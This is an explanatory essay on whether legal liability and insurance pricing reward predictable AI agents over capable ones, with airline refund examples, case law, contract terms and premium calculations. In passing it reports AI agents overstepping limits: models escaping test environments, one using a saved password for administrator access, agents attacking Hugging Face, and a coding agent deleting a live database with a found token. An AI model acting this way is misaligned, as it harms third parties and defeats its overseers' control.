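# Whether liability pressure rewards predictable AI behaviour over capability

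## What does it mean for liability to favour predictable models?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. A company that uses an AI model to answer customers or change their bookings can owe money for the model's mistakes, and many companies buy insurance against this. Liability and insurance both put a cost on mistakes, so they may influence which models companies buy and, in time, which models AI developers build.

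One view is that liability favours predictability over capability. A model's capability is what it can do at its best or on average, which developers usually report as a success rate or as the difficulty of the tasks it completes. Its behavioural variance is how much its behaviour differs from one occasion to the next. Its predictability is how well someone can forecast its behaviour in use from tests and past runs. On this view, a company that faces liability will pay more or accept less capability to get a steady model, because surprises cost it more than modest performance does.

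### An airline and its refund agent

An airline might use an AI agent on its website to handle refund requests. An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it act as well as write. This one reads the booking, applies the fare rules and issues or refuses the refund. The company that trained the model and sells access to it is the *provider*. The airline, which uses the model in its business, is the *deployer*. If the agent promises a refund that the fare rules do not allow, and a customer relies on the promise, the airline may have to pay.

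Something similar happened to Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) recounts how the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

The airline can pass some of this risk to an insurer. It pays a *premium*, a price fixed in advance, usually for a year, and the insurer pays the claims that the policy covers. The insurer assesses the risk, a process called *underwriting*, to decide whether to cover the airline, on what terms and at what price. The main part of the price is the *expected loss*, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the insurer expects 1,000 mishandled refunds a year at $100 each, the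 expected loss is $100,000. The insurer then adds its expenses and a *risk loading*, a charge for its uncertainty and for the capital it holds to cover years with unusually high claims.

An *exclusion* is a clause that removes a kind of loss from an insurance policy. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes one introduced in January 2026 by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers. If an insurer adopts this exclusion, the customer's general liability policy no longer covers injury or damage arising out of generative AI, however predictable the model is.

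### The four links

For liability to move the airline towards a steadier model, all of the following must hold:

1. The airline, as deployer, bears the loss when the agent errs.
2. The airline or its insurer can observe how much the agent's behaviour varies.
3. That variance changes the premium or the terms of cover.
4. The new price or terms change which model the airline buys, or how it uses the model.

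If any step fails, the effect stops. If the provider reimbursed every loss, for example, the airline would have little financial reason to care how erratic the agent was, even if its insurer could measure this well.

The idea that deployers bear the loss has fair support. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance think tank the Geneva Association, notes that providers of generative models usually add liability waivers, which leave liability with the business that serves the customer.

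Observation looks harder. Jia and colleagues expect insurers to struggle to verify the risks of generative AI and how businesses manage them. The airline can observe more, since it holds the agent's logs and receives the complaints. In Jia and colleagues' survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions, 28.7% reported inconsistent AI responses. But it is much harder to measure how inconsistent a model is, or to show an insurer that a competing model is more consistent, than to notice the inconsistency.

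The same report suggests that insurers may charge higher premiums because of uncertainty about how generative AI causes harm. This is too weak to show that liability favours predictable models. If the increase is the same for every generative model, it makes AI more expensive to insure but gives the airline no reason to swap one model for another.

Even if predictable models carry lower premiums, the airline may not choose one. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can price an agent's liability from the identity of the model alone, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. If this is right, the airline's premium will depend heavily on what the agent is allowed to do, and a $200 cap on refunds might lower the premium more than a change of model would. The paper also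 treats automation as acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the sum of the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. A capable model that saves a great deal of staff time could therefore be the better purchase despite a higher premium.

### Four kinds of variance

"Behavioural variance" covers several different things, and a model can be steady in one respect and erratic in another.

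*Between runs.* The refund agent lacks consistency if it gives different answers to the same request under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which an airline agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. They point out that treating customers in the same circumstances differently could itself expose the company to legal claims.

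An agent can be unpredictable across different wordings of the same request. For example, it might book the right flight for a customer who asks for "Friday morning" but the wrong date for one who writes "Friday AM". Running each request five times might not reveal this inconsistency, because the agent could handle each wording the same way every time.

*Between versions.* An agent that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June because the provider has updated the model or the airline has changed the booking system the agent uses. This makes it hard to set a premium for a whole year. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect a policyholder's risk to shift materially before the policy renews, as the company modifies its AI systems and safeguards. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest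 in AI insurance.) An insurer that tested the March version may spend half the year covering a system it has never examined.

A model can be predictable in how severe its failures are. Two agents can fail equally often but do very different amounts of damage. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. For the airline, a mild failure would be refusing a $40 refund, and a severe one would be a night of unauthorised payments to thousands of accounts. Insurers use the term "tail risk" for rare losses that are far larger than the average.

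An insurer would probably worry most about variation in the severity of harm and about changes between model versions, since either can turn a year of low claims into a ruinous one. A customer who complains of unfair treatment is more likely to have experienced variation between runs or between wordings of the same request. So even if liability penalises variance, courts and insurers may penalise different kinds.

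### Repeatable answers and forecastable losses

An insurer can often forecast the total it will pay in claims over a year without knowing how any single request to a model will turn out. A model whose answers are all repeatable can still cause losses that nobody expected.

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a year and each error costs $100. In one case, each request has a one-in-ten chance of error, independent of the others. Nobody can predict which customers will be affected, but the yearly total will be close to 1,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 30. The yearly cost will therefore fall between $94,000 and $106,000 in about 95 years out of 100, which makes the risk easy to price.

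Now suppose the agent is perfectly repeatable and applies one reading of the fare rules to every customer. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the airline revises the rules in a way the agent misreads, and it then gets all 10,000 requests wrong. Those errors cost $1 million, and in other years there is no loss. The expected loss is still $100,000 a year, but the standard deviation is now 3,000 errors, a hundred times what it was. Trout and colleagues explain that, for the same expected loss, an insurer must hold much more capital when losses vary more. The insurer would therefore add a larger risk loading for the agent with the more consistent answers.

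Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line, which can pass an entire defective run before any human notices. The result is thousands of identical claims instead of a claim over one bad unit.

The same thing can happen across companies. Insurers normally manage risk by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated, but Xu and colleagues show mathematically that this fails when one model update can go wrong for every customer at once, because some of the variance remains however many policies the insurer sells. This is called accumulation risk, and it is a current concern because three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) quotes an industry executive on exclusions that some insurers are discussing for events in which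 a single model contributes to losses at many organisations.

This fits the standard test of an insurable risk, which Jia and colleagues describe as one whose losses occur randomly, but with a frequency and severity that insurers can roughly identify. Insurers can accept, and even welcome, randomness in individual cases as long as they can forecast the total.

### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

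The deployer is in a different position because it can act on individual requests before they go wrong. Suppose an airline can choose between two refund agents that each succeed on 90% of 10,000 requests. Agent A always fails on the same tenth, which the airline knows is bereavement fares, while Agent B fails on a random tenth.

With agent A, the airline sends the 1,000 bereavement requests to its staff and lets the agent handle the other 9,000, which it decides correctly. Agent B's errors can't be predicted, so staff would have to check all 10,000 decisions to catch them, and the airline would lose most of the labour it hoped to save. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast between models of equal accuracy and conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

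The case for agent A is strong, but it depends on the airline knowing where the agent fails. Otherwise, every bereaved customer gets the wrong answer and the agent's consistency doesn't help. Repetition can also reduce random errors. If agent B's mistakes on a yes-or-no decision really are independent, the airline can run each request three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. This wouldn't correct agent A's errors on bereavement fares, because it would give the same wrong answer each time.

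The comparison also does not show that predictability beats capability. A stronger agent C that failed at random on only 1% of requests would cost the airline $10,000 a year at $100 an error. Agent A makes no errors once the routing is in place, but it would cost $15,000 if each of its 1,000 diverted requests took $15 of staff time. The airline should then buy the more capable agent, even though it is less predictable. Larger or rarer losses could reverse this result.

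Agent A's advantage also may not reflect a preference for predictability itself. Once staff take over the bereavement fares, agent A causes fewer losses than agent B, so an insurer that cared only about expected loss, not variance, would still quote the airline a lower premium for agent A.

### The rival hypotheses

That ambiguity runs through much of the evidence. At least four accounts of what liability does are plausible, and they predict different things.

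If liability rewards predictability, an insurer comparing two models with the same expected loss should offer a better price or better terms for the one whose losses vary less, and some buyers should choose that model even if it is less capable.

Alternatively, liability may reward only lower average harm. Premiums would then fall as expected losses fell, regardless of the pattern of those losses. Capable models often make fewer mistakes, so the pressure could favour capability, as it did with agent C.

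Liability may instead change the controls around the model and leave the choice of model alone. The airline would keep the most capable agent it could find, but cap the refunds it can issue and send difficult cases to staff. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that such controls can greatly reduce losses. They took 1,000 recorded runs of software-engineering agents and simulated intervening when an agent's actions looked costly enough to justify it. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%, with no change of model. The researchers valued the losses using their own rules, and there is no history of paid claims to check them against. Trout and colleagues observe that two systems built on the same model can fail in radically different ways depending on their guardrails and where they are used.

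The remaining possibility is that liability has little effect on any of this. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers rarely appear so far. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage, meaning older policies that neither mention AI losses nor price them. An airline insured on those terms pays the same premium for an erratic agent as for a steady one. Deployers may face few claims because they only recently began using agents, so the low count is better evidence about the present than about the next few years.

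If an airline dropped an erratic model after its insurance premium rose, that would fit the predictability account, but it would fit the average-harm account equally well if the model also lost more money on average. Distinguishing the two accounts requires comparing models with equal expected losses but different variance, then checking whether the buyer changed the model or the rules around it.

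## Who pays when a deployed model causes a loss?

A loss stays with whoever suffers it first unless the law or a contract moves it. When an airline's AI refund agent misleads a passenger, the passenger loses money first. A court may order the airline to repay the passenger, and the airline may then try to recover the money from the model's provider. Either step can fail, and whoever ends up paying has the strongest reason to want a more predictable model.

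### The Air Canada decision

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) illustrates the first step. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

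The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a company carelessly gave out wrong information and a customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

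This reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot treated other customers. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without any evidence of an error rate. The airline would have owed Moffatt the same amount whether the chatbot misled every bereaved customer or only Moffatt. The decision supports the idea that deployers bear losses, but it does not indicate that a tribunal would be more lenient with a deployer whose model is predictable.

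The Air Canada decision is also a weak basis for general conclusions, because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts and the airline defended itself poorly. It relied on the terms of its tariff without producing the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proven a contractual defence. An airline that submitted clear terms might do better. An $812 award will not change anyone's choice of model unless many customers bring claims. Most people would probably give up over a sum like that and bear the loss themselves.

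### When one company is both provider and deployer

Some of the largest claims so far involve companies that both train a model and show its answers to the public. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, a summary that Google's model writes above search results. According to Wolf River, the summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company, and customers cancelled contracts as a result. Wolf River is seeking at least $110 million. At the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether Google was liable.

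*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end a similar claim over false statements by its AI. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a German court found in June that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, a ruling Google is contesting. The American decision only lets the case continue, so the Munich ruling is stronger evidence that a provider can be liable for what its model writes.

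James Keene's case against Google bears more directly on variance. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out the allegations of Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative. A federal judge allowed part of them to proceed in September. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving a life sentence for multiple convictions, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says that false statements continued into September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong. If he is right, the model's falsehoods changed from one occasion to the next, which would make them hard to correct one at a time. But the variation doesn't obviously help Google, because American defamation law generally requires some fault by the publisher, and a complaint from the victim makes it harder for the publisher to claim it didn't know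 the statements were false.

Lawsuits over what AI agents do are newer than those over what models write. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over an alleged attack by 700 of its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) describes them as test agents and points out that the hacked company pays for the cleanup after such a break-in. By default, the victim bears the loss when a stranger's agent does damage. Hugging Face did not choose the model, so it could not have picked a more predictable one.

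When a business buys access to a model, the provider and the deployer are usually separate. None of these cases shows how a court would divide a loss between them.

### Negligence and the cost of precautions

Most claims against a deployer will probably be for negligence. The victim has to show that the deployer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for California legislators, explains that a defendant breaches the duty when its conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

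The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for "unreasonable" in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke away from its moorings. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

If the precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side is the expected loss that it would prevent.

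Suppose an airline's AI agent can cancel bookings, and each year there is a 2% chance that it wrongly cancels thousands of them at once, costing passengers $2 million. The airline could prevent this by paying $20,000 a year for staff to approve all bulk cancellations. The expected annual loss is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000, which is more than the approval step costs, so an airline that skips that step is negligent.

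Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell juries to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and in medicine the standard has often been what doctors customarily do. The formula is still useful because it shows what the parties dispute. Switching to a steadier model is also a precaution in principle, and its burden includes any capability the airline gives up. But the passengers' lawyers would find it much easier to point to a missing approval step than to prove that another model would have behaved better. Negligence law therefore seems more likely to push deployers towards controls than towards different models.

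### Is surprise a defence?

Hand's formula uses the probability that a reasonable company would have estimated beforehand, so unpredictability can help a defendant. If nothing in the airline's tests or in other companies' experience suggested that agents cancel bookings in bulk, a careful airline might have put the chance at 0.1%. The expected loss would then be $2,000, and the airline would not be negligent for declining to spend $20,000, even if the cancellations later happened.

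Now suppose that in June the agent cancels forty bookings for no apparent reason, and staff restore them before anyone misses a flight. The airline should revise its estimate, perhaps to 5%, which makes the expected loss $100,000. The agent and the available precaution have not changed, but continuing without the approval step is now plainly careless. If no affordable precaution would work, using the agent at all may be careless.

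Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports on a nonprofit's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were running amok without proper safeguards. If the nonprofit can prove this, the agents' erratic behaviour becomes part of the case against OpenAI.

Surprise is also a weaker defence than the first version of the airline example suggests, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Language models are well known to give false answers sometimes, so a deployer could hardly call one unforeseeable, even if nobody could have guessed which customer would receive it.

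The range of foreseeable harm from AI agents is growing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in its 2026 share prospectus that four models had escaped their testing environments and reached real computer systems. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that one of them found a saved password and used it to gain administrator access to an outside organisation's system. Disclosures like this make it harder for any company to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to misuse a password. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that cyber incidents carried out by agents will increasingly count as foreseeable risks. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence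 of inadequate safeguards. These are forecasts by lawyers and consultants, since few such cases have reached a verdict.

Negligence law does not simply favour predictable models either, because predictability protects a deployer only if the deployer acts on what it can predict. The refund agent described earlier always fails on bereavement fares. Once the airline knows this, the harm is foreseeable, and the airline has almost no defence if it leaves the agent in charge of those fares. The owner of an agent that fails in a strange, previously unseen way has a better argument, at least the first time.

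Negligence covers what a reasonable company would have discovered as well as what the defendant knew. A company that doesn't test its agents avoids creating a record that it knew about a fault, but if it never tested an agent with the power to cancel bookings, it would have trouble persuading a jury that its ignorance was reasonable.

### The defence that the AI acted on its own

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously and that no human or company is therefore to blame. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly caused the harm. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In 2024, Utah adopted a similar rule for violations of its consumer protection laws.

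AB 316 changed less than it might seem to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the defence the bill bars did not appear to have been used in California and would probably have failed anyway. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would remove key arguments about foreseeability and risk imposing strict liability (liability without fault). The enacted text largely addresses this objection by still allowing a defendant to present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

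So an airline in California cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent made its own decision. It can still argue that no reasonable airline would have expected the decision, or that the provider caused the problem with a faulty update. The difference between these arguments is small, and courts will have to decide where it lies. An earlier analysis by the Assembly's Judiciary Committee described the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final wording still allows much of that argument.

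Federal law is less settled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. If every company involved took reasonable care and an agent still did damage, a negligence claim would fail and the victim would bear the loss.

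### Product liability in America and Europe

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. In American law, a product can be defective because it departs from its intended design, because the design is unsafe, or because it lacks an adequate warning. The last two raise some of the same questions as negligence. In many states, for example, a victim who claims that a design was unsafe has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

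It is unclear whether product liability law applies to AI models. According to Almazora, Anthropic told investors that it could face product liability claims and that whether AI systems are products or services remains an open legal question. The answer affects who pays, because when several companies are responsible for a defective product, the victim can often collect the full amount from any one of them, even if another cannot pay its share. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that courts could extend this rule to AI applications if they decide that these are products.

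The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

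Under the directive, unpredictability is mostly bad for the manufacturer:

- A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.
- In judging safety, a court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release.
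- A manufacturer cannot escape by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states can restrict this defence. This defence would be difficult to use for a well-known weakness, such as a model's tendency to invent answers.

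However, the directive changes little for the airline. It gives rights only to natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, or data used for such purposes. It would not cover Moffatt's overpriced ticket or the airline's own losses from a malfunctioning agent. The directive matters much more for a company that builds a model into a car or a medical device, because that company is the manufacturer of the finished product. The model's provider may be liable alongside it as the maker of a defective component. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

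### What the contracts leave with the deployer

The contract between the provider and the deployer usually determines which of them pays. In the standard business terms that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud published in 2025, each company disclaims any warranty that the model's output will be accurate. Each also caps its total liability, in most circumstances, at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits.

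All three also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the customer. These indemnities mainly concern intellectual property. The provider will generally defend the airline, subject to conditions, if a publisher sues because the model's output copied the publisher's text, but the indemnity does not apply if a passenger sues because the agent gave the wrong fare rule. The customer in turn promises to cover some claims against the provider, such as those arising from the customer's breach of the usage rules.

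Suppose the airline pays its provider $60,000 a year and the agent issues $2 million in refunds that it should have refused. Even if the airline proved that the provider had broken the contract, it would recover at most $60,000 and be left with at least $1.94 million in losses. With no warranty of accuracy, it may recover nothing. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but small companies normally have to accept the standard ones. If the airline's insurer has excluded AI losses, the airline pays from its own funds.

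An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows that a deployer can bear a loss even when nobody sues. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the software company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in PocketOS's test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. At least four companies had some part in this: the model's provider, the maker of the coding tool, the cloud host and PocketOS. But PocketOS lost the data, and under terms like those above it would have had little chance of recovering the full cost from the model's provider.

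The caps leave most of the loss with the deployer, which gives it a financial reason to care how its agents behave. This makes the first step in the argument fairly strong. But the caps also weaken the provider's incentives. A provider owes a customer at most a year's fees, however badly its model fails, so it will feel most of the pressure indirectly, when customers refuse to buy.

Contractual caps on liability don't bind outsiders to the contract, such as Hugging Face, and under the European directive a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Anthropic has warned investors that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over the acts of autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also considers the law unsettled on when an agent's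 action can bind the organisation that deployed it. If an airline's agent agreed to buy 500 hotel rooms, for example, the airline might deny having agreed, and the hotel might then try to recover its loss from the AI provider.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Regulators can pressure providers without waiting for a deployer or a victim to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing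 and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, the Free Press Journal reports. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool behaves unexpectedly. If regulators and courts decide that the user should not be, providers would bear losses from unpredictable behaviour that deployers would otherwise bear. That would give providers more reason to build predictable models, but deployers less reason to pay for them.

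Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models, Curi reports. This is direct evidence that a leading provider thinks legal pressure could affect its models, but weak evidence of how they would change. Companies use prospectuses to list whatever might go wrong, and Anthropic's risk factors fill about 94 pages, according to Almazora. A redesigned model might behave more consistently, but it might equally refuse more requests or have less freedom to act. Anthropic had by then suspended some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error. Almazora links those steps to the models' escapes from testing and does not suggest that the threat of liability prompted them.

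## Does liability penalise variance or only average harm?

Compensation is normally proportional to harm. If an airline's AI agent overcharges one passenger by $500, the airline owes $500, and if it overcharges a thousand passengers by that amount, the airline owes $500,000. Liability then penalises only average harm, and a company that cares only about its long-run average cost has no reason to prefer a model whose harms vary less. A company does have reason to avoid variance if it dislikes large losses, if its insurer has to hold capital against them, or if nobody knows how likely they are. That reason is weaker if the company could not pay for a large loss anyway.

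### A company that looks only at the average

Economists call a company risk-neutral if it regards a certain loss of $50,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $500,000 as equally bad. If a risk-neutral company has to pay for all the harm its agent does, it will choose the agent and the controls that minimise

cost of the agent and its controls + E[L]

where E[L] is the expected loss. Variance does not appear in the sum.

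Suppose an airline has two booking agents, A and B. Each makes 100,000 decisions a year, and each error costs the airline $500. Agent A has an independent 0.1% chance of error on every decision, so it makes about 100 errors a year. These cost about $50,000, with a standard deviation of about $5,000. Agent B makes no errors in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a single defect causes 1,000 errors, which cost $500,000. Its average annual cost is also $50,000, but the standard deviation is $150,000.

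A risk-neutral airline would be indifferent between these agents. If agent B saved even $1,000 a year more in staff time, the airline would choose it.

A risk-neutral insurer would be indifferent too. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, consider an insurer that sells m policies, each of which pays out L if a loss occurs. If p_j is the probability of exactly j losses, the insurer breaks even at the premium r for which

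m × r = sum over j of (j × p_j × L)

The premium is therefore the expected loss per policy. It is the same whether the losses are unrelated or all happen together.

This result depends on the airline paying for all the harm. Few people sue over $500, so perhaps only one in five of agent A's victims makes a claim, and the airline pays $10,000 a year. The same defect harms all of agent B's victims, so a lawyer can combine their claims more easily, and the airline might pay the full $500,000 in a bad year. The airline's expected liability would then be $50,000 a year with agent B and $10,000 with agent A. Even a risk-neutral airline would prefer agent A, although the two agents do equal harm on average.

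### Why companies avoid large losses

Shareholders who own parts of many companies can mostly ignore one company's bad year, but its managers can't. Hogarth and Kunreuther cite economic research on managers who receive a share of profits but suffer a large penalty if the firm becomes insolvent. These managers avoid risk, even where shareholders would prefer that they didn't. Bankruptcy also brings costs, such as legal fees, that a volatile company is more likely to incur.

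Taxes can penalise variance even if nobody dislikes risk. Suppose the booking business earns $200,000 a year before these losses and pays 20% tax on its profits, with no relief for loss-making years. With agent A it keeps about $120,000 a year after tax. With agent B it keeps $160,000 in a good year and loses $300,000 in a bad one, for an average of $114,000. The extra variance costs $6,000 a year. Real tax systems often let companies set losses against later profits, which reduces the difference.

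Xu and colleagues give an approximation for the most that a risk-averse buyer would pay for insurance:

E[L] + ρ × Var[L] / (2 × E[L])

Here Var[L] is the variance of the loss, which is the square of its standard deviation, and ρ measures how much the buyer dislikes risk. If ρ is 0.1, the airline would pay $25 above the expected loss to avoid agent A's variance, and $22,500 to avoid agent B's. An uninsured airline this averse to risk would give up about $22,000 a year in other benefits, including capability, to have agent A instead of agent B.

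The value of ρ is only illustrative, and the approximation is rough for losses as large as agent B's. A $500,000 loss would be negligible for a major airline, so its ρ for a loss of that size would be close to zero, but the same loss might put a small travel agency out of business. Risk aversion is therefore most likely to affect the choice of model when the loss from the worst failure is large compared with the company's resources.

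### The insurer's capital charge

An airline that buys insurance passes the variance to its insurer, which must be able to pay in a bad year. Xu and colleagues include this cost in their premium formula:

P = (1 + θ)E[L] + λCVaR95

P is the premium, and θ is a percentage added to the expected loss to cover expenses and similar costs. CVaR95, the conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Xu and colleagues apply the formula to one task at a time, but for an annual policy CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. The last term is the risk loading, and λ is roughly the yearly cost of holding each dollar of capital.

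If θ is zero and λ is 0.1, the premiums for the two booking agents are as follows:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Standard deviation | about $5,000 | $150,000 |
| CVaR95 | about $60,000 | $500,000 |
| Premium | about $56,000 | $100,000 |

Agent B has a bad year one time in ten, so the worst 5% of years are all bad and its CVaR95 is the full $500,000. Its errors all come from one defect, so it is the more repeatable agent, but like the refund agent that misread the revised fare rules, it costs more to insure, by $44,000 a year. An airline that tested both agents by running each request several times would probably conclude that agent B was the safer purchase.

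Part of agent A's loading would remain even if its losses never varied. An agent that lost exactly $50,000 every year would have a CVaR95 of $50,000 and a premium of $55,000. Variance therefore adds about $1,000 to agent A's premium and $45,000 to agent B's.

The formula also gives the reduction in average harm needed to offset higher variance. For agent B to be as cheap to insure as agent A, the yearly chance of its defect would have to fall from 10% to about 3.7%, which would bring its expected loss to about $18,700, or 63% less than agent A's. If capital were cheaper and λ were 0.01, agent B's expected loss would need to be only about 9% lower than agent A's. Liability can therefore favour either low variance or low average harm, depending largely on what the insurer pays for capital.

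Xu and colleagues use higher values of λ. In one of their examples, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then runs a change on a live customer database. They put the expected loss at $6,453 and CVaR95 at about $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium is $12,324, of which the tail charge makes up 45%. The losses are their own estimates, as in their other tests.

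Even that charge may be too low for an insurer that relies on premiums alone. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of the researchers' simulated periods. The figure rose to 79.8% with λ at 1, but fewer customers were then willing to buy. Agent B's premium, for example, would be $550,000 with λ at 1, which is more than the airline could ever lose in a year. Insurers normally avoid such prices by holding outside capital, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and pooling many policies.

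### Pooling and shared defects

The insurer would charge $100,000 if agent B's policy were the only one it had sold. Suppose instead that it covers 1,000 airlines, each using an agent like B with its own unrelated defect. Each year will be a bad one for about 100 of them. The standard deviation of the average claim is $150,000 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about $4,700. If the insurer calculates the premium on the whole pool, it falls to about $56,000 per airline, the same as for a single agent A. An insurer with many unrelated customers therefore has little reason to penalise agent B.

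If all 1,000 airlines use the same model and the defect is in the model itself, every airline has its bad year at the same time. As noted earlier, pooling cannot remove this kind of variance, and Xu and colleagues calculate how much of it remains in a very large pool. Let q be the chance of the shared failure, μ₁ the average claim when it happens and μ₀ the average claim when it doesn't. The variance of the average claim approaches

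q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The total variance has two parts. One comes from differences between customers within the same year, and it shrinks as the insurer adds policies. The other comes from the difference between good years and bad years, and adding policies does not reduce it. For agent B, q is 0.1 and the claims are $500,000 in a bad year and zero in a good one, so the standard deviation is $150,000, the same as for one policy.

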